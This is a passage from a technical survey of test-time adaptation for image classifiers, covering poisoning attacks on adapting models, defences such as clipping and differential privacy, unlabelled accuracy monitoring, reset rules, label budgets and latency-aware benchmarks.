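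*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) reports that even a small share of hostile inputs significantly damaged performance, although the attacker couldn't control where they fell in the stream. All the methods tested, including Tent, adapt the feature extractor.

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that such results may exaggerate the danger. Their attacker knows the starting model and sees the answers to their own inputs, but can't see the current parameters or anyone else's inputs. The researchers tested seven adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives error rates on other people's inputs for five of them, under whichever of seven attacks did the most damage.

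| Error rate (%) | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7 | 73.9 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 45.2 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 26.8 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 19.1 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 18.3 |

The unadapted model's error rate was 43.8%. Under attack, Tent did far worse than this, and EATA, a more selective version of Tent, did slightly worse. The other three methods kept most of their benefit. On ImageNet-C, all four methods tested under attack still beat the unadapted model.

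This attacker was unrealistic in other ways, though. It supplied half of the stream and could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, which a person would probably notice. An attacker with a smaller share of a busy service's traffic would presumably do less damage.

None of these three studies tested a method that adapts only the last layer. The example with five unknown inputs is a reason for caution, because T3A treats any input it classifies confidently the same way, whoever sent it. LAME carries nothing over between batches, so a hostile input could affect only its own batch. Fair Context Learning handles each image separately, so an attacker cannot affect other users' predictions. An operator whose customers share one adapting model could get similar protection by keeping separate adapted weights for each customer.

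### Which defences reduce the damage?

Su and colleagues added defences one at a time to a method that, like Tent, lowers prediction entropy. They used two attacks, one with hostile inputs that produce uncertain predictions and one with inputs that the model confidently misclassifies.

| Error rate on other people's inputs (%) | Uncertain hostile inputs | Confident hostile inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73.9 | 54.1 |
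| Entropy filter | 35.9 | 46.2 |
| Also requires agreement between altered copies | 20.1 | 24.0 |
| Also averages the model slowly over time | 19.8 | 20.2 |

The entropy filter halved the damage from uncertain inputs but did much less against confident ones, which are also the kind T3A keeps in its support sets. All three defences together brought the error rate close to its level without an attack. Su and colleagues added the defences in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show how well slow averaging would work by itself. They also used the same two attacks throughout, and an attacker who planned around the defences might do more damage.

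For methods that recompute batch statistics, Wu and colleagues recommend blending in the statistics from training, which an attacker can't change. They also used only the training statistics in some of the later layers. Together, these two defences cut the success rate of attacks on an ordinary ImageNet model by about 50%, with almost no loss of accuracy, but a larger number of hostile inputs could still overcome them.

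### Limiting what any one input can do

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy*, limit each input's influence in order to protect privacy. Adapted weights depend on past inputs, which might include faces or medical images, and someone who inspects or queries the model could learn about them. Their method changes how a model such as Tent updates its normalisation layers:

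1. It computes a separate gradient for each input, which is the change that the input alone would call for.
2. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. This is called clipping.
3. It adds up the gradients, adds random Gaussian noise, and divides by the batch size.

Clipping was useful even without the noise. On ImageNet-C, with adaptation continuing through all 15 corruptions, it raised Tent's accuracy from 60.8% to 64.9%. Four other methods gained between 0.1 and 1.7 points. Clipping the batch's average gradient instead didn't help. Shortening the average doesn't change its direction, which one input can still determine if its gradient is 20 times as long as the others'.

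The noise provides the formal guarantee. Suppose two streams differ in just one input. For any set of possible outcomes S, differential privacy requires

P(outcome in S, first stream) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in S, second stream) + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but needs more noise. Li and colleagues set δ to one in a million. At ε = 20, Tent with clipping and noise scored 62.9%, better than ordinary Tent but 2 points below clipping alone. At ε = 1, it scored 2.3 points below ordinary Tent and about 6 points below clipping alone. The private versions of the other four methods were 1.2 to 2.9 points less accurate than the originals at ε = 20. Computing time rose by at most 28%.

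### What does the guarantee promise about poisoning?

The guarantee also limits how much a single hostile input can change the model's behaviour. Suppose the random noise gives the adapted model a 1% chance of misclassifying a particular image. If an attacker replaces one ordinary input in the stream with a hostile one, that chance rises to at most about 2.7% when ε = 1.

The limit weakens quickly as the attacker replaces more inputs, because each replacement can multiply the chance by another factor of e^ε. Five replacements at ε = 1 allow a factor of 148, so a 1% chance could in principle become a certainty. At ε = 20, the factor for a single input is about 485 million. The guarantee therefore provides no useful limit on an attacker who controls half the stream. Such an attack might still fail in practice, but Li and colleagues didn't test poisoning, and they describe the robustness of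 their updates as measured by experiment, not guaranteed.

Privacy can also interfere with other defences. Li and colleagues removed the entropy filters from their private versions of EATA and SAR, because a filter's decisions depend on the inputs and change how many inputs contribute to an update. They found a way to keep some filters without breaking the privacy guarantee, but it didn't improve accuracy. They also had to avoid batch normalisation, which lets one input affect another's gradient.

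These experiments covered only normalisation layers, but the same idea could apply to prototypes. T3A's entries have length one, so replacing one of n entries moves their average by at most 2/n. Adding enough noise for ε = 1 to an average of 100 entries would typically change a class's score by about 0.09. In the earlier example of a hospital mistaken for a school, the two scores differed by 0.02, so this much noise could easily change the prediction. A larger support set would need less noise per score. But T3A recalculates its prototypes from many of the same entries after every batch, and each recalculation would reveal a little more about them, so more noise would be needed overall.

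## How can an operator decide, without labels, whether to keep adapting?

The operator of an adapting classifier can see its predictions and confidence, but not its accuracy. Confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy, because methods such as Tent raise it whether or not the predictions improve. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy and 80% average confidence, and adaptation raises its confidence to 90% while its accuracy falls to 78%. An operator who estimated accuracy from confidence would think the error rate had halved to 10%, when it had risen to 22%.

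In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer and colleagues tried this naive estimate as a baseline for their own monitor. It missed the failure of every adaptation method on the yearbook portraits, and it raised a false alarm for CoTTA on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

### What the monitor measures

The monitor tracks the running error, which is the error rate averaged over all steps since deployment, using whichever version of the model was in use at each step. The alarm should sound when the running error exceeds the source model's error on its original kind of data by more than a tolerance, which the experiments set at 5 points.

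Because the operator can't observe errors, the monitor flags suspect predictions. A prediction is suspect if its uncertainty, 1 minus the highest class probability, is above a threshold. The monitor sets the threshold to the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones on 1,000 labelled examples of the original data. After every update, it resets the threshold using the adapted model's predictions on the same examples, so if Tent makes all predictions more confident, the threshold falls too. The probabilities don't have to be accurate, as long as wrong answers tend to be less certain than right ones.

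The error rate on the stream equals

(suspect predictions) − (suspect but correct) + (wrong but not suspect),

with each term a share of all predictions. The last two terms are unknown. The monitor assumes that, on average over the stream, the "suspect but correct" share is no larger than the same share in the original data plus the "wrong but not suspect" share on the stream. It follows that

running error ≥ (suspect share on the stream) − (suspect-but-correct share in the original data),

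and the operator can estimate both terms on the right without new labels.

### One alarm, with numbers

Suppose the source model gets 4% of the 1,000 labelled examples wrong. The monitor adds about 6 points to allow for the limited sample size and another 5 points for the tolerance, which puts the limit at 15%. Another 3% of the examples are suspect, but the model classifies them correctly.

On the stream, 25% of predictions are suspect, so the running error should be at least 25 − 3 = 22%. The monitor subtracts an allowance for chance from this figure. If the allowance is 10 points after a few batches, the cautious estimate is 12% and there is no alarm. When more data reduce the allowance to 6 points, the estimate rises to 16% and the alarm sounds.

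The alarm is right if, say, 5% of the predictions are suspect but correct and 4% are wrong but not suspect. The true error is then 24%, and the assumption holds because 5 is less than 3 + 4. But a new photographic style might only lower the model's confidence. If 18% of predictions are suspect but correct and 1% are wrong but not suspect, the true error is 8%, which is within the tolerance, but the alarm still sounds. The operator could tell the two cases apart only with labels from the stream.

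If the assumption holds and the examples are independent, the chance of any false alarm over the whole deployment is at most 20% with the settings used in the experiments. This limit accounts for the monitor checking after every batch. An ordinary significance test repeated that often would have far more chances to raise a false alarm. Long runs of one class violate the independence condition.

The monitor has no matching guarantee against missed failures. Confident mistakes, like those SICL would miss, are never suspect, and they even make the monitor's assumption easier to satisfy. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

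A long record of low error also delays the alarm. If a model's error rate is 5% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 50%, the running average takes another 286 batches to pass 15%, even if someone labels everything. After only 100 good batches, it takes 29. An operator could restart the average from time to time, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Which failures did it catch?

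Schirmer and colleagues got the same outcome on each stream with Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT.

| Stream | Did the running error pass the limit? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | no | none |
| ImageNet photographs with heavy noise | yes, immediately | in under 25 batches of 32 |
| Yearbook portraits | yes | prompt |
| Satellite images | no, although error rose | none |

When they increased the noise gradually instead, the alarm came somewhat later than one that used the labels. They warn that the delay may still be too long where a late warning does much more harm than a false one.

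The monitor also detected a collapse. With its learning rate set far too high, Tent soon assigned every image to one class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. It could have missed the collapse, because it relies on the collapsing model's own uncertainty. It probably worked because a collapsed model also gets nearly all the labelled examples wrong, so the best threshold marks almost everything as suspect.

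For T3A and STAD, however, the estimate of the running error was so low that the alarm failed to go off under severe shifts. Schirmer and colleagues blame the rescaling of the class weight vectors, which leaves little variation in uncertainty. For example, with 1,000 class weights at right angles to each other, and all weights and representations of length one, the uncertainty is 99.73% for an input exactly on a class weight and 99.80% for one halfway between two. A tiny overall change in the scores can therefore push nearly every input across the threshold. Replacing uncertainty with the squared distance to the nearest prototype gave much more useful estimates for both methods. That test covered only heavy noise, so it's unclear how well distance would work when fashions or products change.

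The monitor requires labelled original data, which a supplier may have withheld. After each update, it runs the adapted model on all of this data. With 1,000 examples and batches of 32, it processes about 31 extra images for every new one. Last-layer methods avoid most of this computation because the feature extractor never changes, so the operator can compute the 1,000 representations once and store them. Schirmer and colleagues report that 100 examples worked almost as well. This is surprising because the margin given by their printed formula would then grow from 6 points to 19.

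### Keep the source model for comparison

An alarm can go off because the data have become harder or because adaptation has damaged the model. Comparing the adapted model with the source model helps distinguish the two. For last-layer methods, this takes almost no extra compute, because both models use the same representation and differ only in a set of dot products. For methods that change the feature extractor, it takes a second pass through the network, which *Tempora* describes as often too demanding for small devices.

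Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, use the share of inputs on which the two models predict different classes as a sign of how far the data have shifted. This share can't show which model is right, since a useful adaptation must also change some predictions, but it does limit how much their accuracies can differ. If the models disagree on 3% of inputs, their accuracies can't differ by more than 3 percentage points.

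If the adapted and source models disagree on 30% of inputs, a few labels can show which is more accurate, and the operator should label only disagreements. Suppose that in 50 randomly chosen disagreements the adapted model is right in 30 cases, the source model in 10 and neither in 10. The adapted model's lead in accuracy is then (30 − 10)/50 × 30% = 12 points, give or take about 7. With 50 labels spread over the whole stream, the margin would be about 13 points, too wide to rule out that adapting had lowered accuracy.

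### Resetting on a schedule or on a signal

If adaptation caused the problem, the operator can restore the source weights. RDumb, a method that Lim and colleagues use as a baseline, does this at fixed intervals, such as every 1,000 steps. They found that accuracy dropped substantially after each reset and took time to recover. A fixed schedule suits benchmarks whose conditions change at regular intervals, but conditions after deployment seldom change so regularly.

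Other methods wait for a warning sign. SAR resets when its average prediction entropy falls too low, and OriTTA when its stored inputs pile up in one class. Lim and colleagues' method, ASR, averages the class scores over a batch, turns them into probabilities p̂ and computes their concentration:

C = Σ_k p̂_k log p̂_k.

With ten classes, C is −2.30 if the probabilities are even and 0 if one class has all the probability. ASR resets when C rises above its running average. The further C rises above that average, the more of the network ASR resets, starting with the layers nearest the output, where Lim and colleagues expect the damage to begin.

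On a long stream of blended corruptions, the correlation between C and accuracy was 0.88. Lim and colleagues report a 44% improvement over the best earlier method on the hardest version of that benchmark, but ASR also includes a way to recover lost knowledge, so the improvement can't be attributed to the resets alone.

Unlike OriTTA's check, the rule can mistake a long run of zebras for collapse. It will also eventually reset a healthy model, because ordinary values fluctuate around their average. With only one adapted layer, the operator can't keep part of the adaptation by resetting fewer layers. On the yearbook portraits, a reset in 1990 would restore the templates of 1930–1969. If the source model is also doing badly, resetting won't help, and the operator needs to retrain.

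### When is a label worth buying?

Labels can also guide the adaptation itself. Earlier methods ask for labels in every batch. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, set a budget, such as one label for every five batches, and decide as the stream arrives when to spend it:

1. The method counts the confident predictions in the batch, meaning those with entropy below 40% of the maximum.
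2. It compares this count with those of the last 250 batches. With a budget of one label per five batches, it normally asks for a label if the count is in the top 20%.
3. If it has overspent, it becomes stricter. After 100 batches the target is 20 labels, so if it has used 25, only the top 10% of counts qualify.
4. If it is more than one label behind, it asks for one regardless of the count.

WISE-ATTA requests a label when the model is confident, so that the model can absorb a single correction without being destabilised. Within the batch, it picks the image whose prediction differs most from that of a slowly updated copy of the model, since that prediction is still changing.

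The table gives error rates on artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and sketches. ETA is a version of Tent that skips uncertain and repetitive inputs, and it uses no labels.

| Error rate (%), batches of 64 | Renditions, ResNet-50 | Renditions, ViT-B/16 | Sketches, ResNet-50 | Sketches, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETA, no labels | 54.0 | 48.8 | 64.3 | 59.4 |
| One label per five batches, evenly spaced | 55.0 | 48.1 | 68.3 | 60.8 |
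| One per five batches, WISE-ATTA's timing | 53.4 | 44.7 | 66.2 | 58.7 |
| One per two batches, WISE-ATTA's timing | 52.2 | 44.2 | 65.3 | 58.0 |
| One per batch | 51.2 | 42.6 | 63.8 | 57.2 |

At the smallest budget, fewer than 100 labels for all 30,000 renditions, good timing lowered the error by 1.6 to 3.4 points compared with even spacing. But evenly spaced labels did worse than ETA, a label-free method, in three of the four columns, and WISE-ATTA still did worse than ETA on sketches with ResNet-50. An operator should therefore try a better label-free method before paying for labels.

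Huzaifa and colleagues also tested which layers to train when a label arrives. WISE-ATTA adapts the normalisation layers without labels and uses each label to train the last layer. Training only the last layer on labels was the most stable choice, while training deeper parts of the ResNet on single labels consistently made it worse.

Training on late labels can make a model much less accurate. With one label per two batches, the transformer's error on sketches was 58.0% when labels arrived immediately, 67.9% when they arrived 50 batches late and 93.0% when they arrived 200 batches late. The ResNet's error on renditions rose only from 52.3% to 54.6%. If people need a day to label an image, it's safer to use the label to check the model's original prediction than to train the current model on it. The images used for this check must be a random sample. WISE-ATTA doesn't choose images at random,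 so its labels can't give a fair estimate of accuracy.

### What if the answer comes too late?

*Tempora* scores adaptation methods in three situations where time matters:

- **Fixed arrivals.** Batches keep coming whether or not the model is ready, and a missed batch scores zero.
- **Impatient users.** Every batch gets an answer, but the value of a correct one shrinks with the wait, falling to half at a chosen time.
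- **A limited budget.** The method can adapt until it has used a fixed amount of extra time, and then the model stays frozen.

The main test ran nine methods with a ResNet-50 on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, in batches of 64 images. The unadapted model took about 39 milliseconds per batch. In the table's middle column, a new batch arrives every 40 milliseconds, and in the last column, a correct answer loses half its value at 50 milliseconds.

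| Score (%) | No time limit | Fixed arrivals | Impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| NEO | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| LAME | 17.4 | 17.3 | 17.0 |
| Recomputed batch statistics | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.4 |
| Tent | 42.9 | 16.6 | 6.5 |
| ETA | 48.4 | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| SAR | 44.1 | 7.8 | 2.7 |
| CMF | 49.1 | 11.5 | 3.8 |

CMF, which filters its weight updates like a Kalman filter, was the most accurate method without a time limit but came first in only 29 of the 240 timed tests. ETA produced predictions for 41% of the inputs that arrived at a fixed rate, and 45.6% of those predictions were correct, which gave it a score of 18.7%. When batches arrived half as often, ETA's score rose to 39.2% and passed that of recomputing batch statistics, so a modest amount of extra time between batches can reverse the ranking.

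*Tempora* didn't test T3A or STAD. NEO, the most similar method in the table, added almost no time and never scored below the source model. On a vision transformer, it won 81 of 225 timed tests, though it was never the most accurate method when time was unlimited. If T3A and STAD were as slow relative to the source model as they were on the satellite images, T3A would take 1.8 times as long as the source model and answer a little over half of the fixed arrivals, while STAD's unoptimised code would answer about 3%.

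When adaptation can't improve accuracy, any delay it causes only does harm. On ImageNetV2, where adaptation again gained almost nothing, Tent scored 9.8% with impatient users, compared with 62.5% for the source model.

Stopping adaptation can be dangerous too. When the limited budget allowed one second of extra time, most gradient-based methods had to freeze after fewer than 20 batches on most corruptions, and accuracy then fell to 0.1%. These methods had discarded the normalisation statistics from training and hadn't yet gathered good replacements. SHOT, which kept the original statistics, still scored 32.2% after freezing. An operator who plans to switch adaptation off should therefore test the frozen model first. Freezing a last-layer method is simpler because the feature extractor hasn't changed.

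### Choosing settings before deployment

Every safeguard adds settings, such as the monitor's tolerance or the starting value of ASR's running average. The operator has to choose them without the test labels that researchers used to tune many published results. Choosing the settings that give the lowest entropy is a bad rule, because a model that puts every input in one class with full confidence has zero entropy.

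Old labels are most useful for rehearsing deployment on past data. For the yearbook task, an operator could train a model on portraits from 1930–1959, let each candidate setting adapt to 1960–1969 without labels, and then score the results with the labels. This test is harder and more realistic than the one Iwasawa and Matsuo used to choose T3A's memory size, because their held-back images came from the same domains as the training data. The rehearsal should also copy the batch size and class order expected in deployment, because STAD's best settings for shuffled photographs were the reverse of those for class-sorted ones.

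A rehearsal can't include changes that haven't happened yet. For those, the operator can record some unlabelled inputs after deployment, replay them with each setting and estimate each setting's accuracy. Schirmer and colleagues describe two families of label-free estimates. Some learn a confidence threshold on labelled original data and apply it to the new predictions. Others measure how often several models disagree, or how often one model's predictions differ between runs with random parts switched off. The theory behind the disagreement estimates requires good calibration, which adaptation can damage, and disagreement doesn't reveal mistakes that the models share.

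Label-free estimates are therefore better at rejecting bad settings than at ranking good ones. In the collapse experiment, the monitor could tell a working learning rate from one that ruined the model, but that is an easy case. If several settings pass and score about the same in rehearsal, the safest is the one whose predictions differ least from the source model's, because accuracy can fall by at most the share of predictions that changed.
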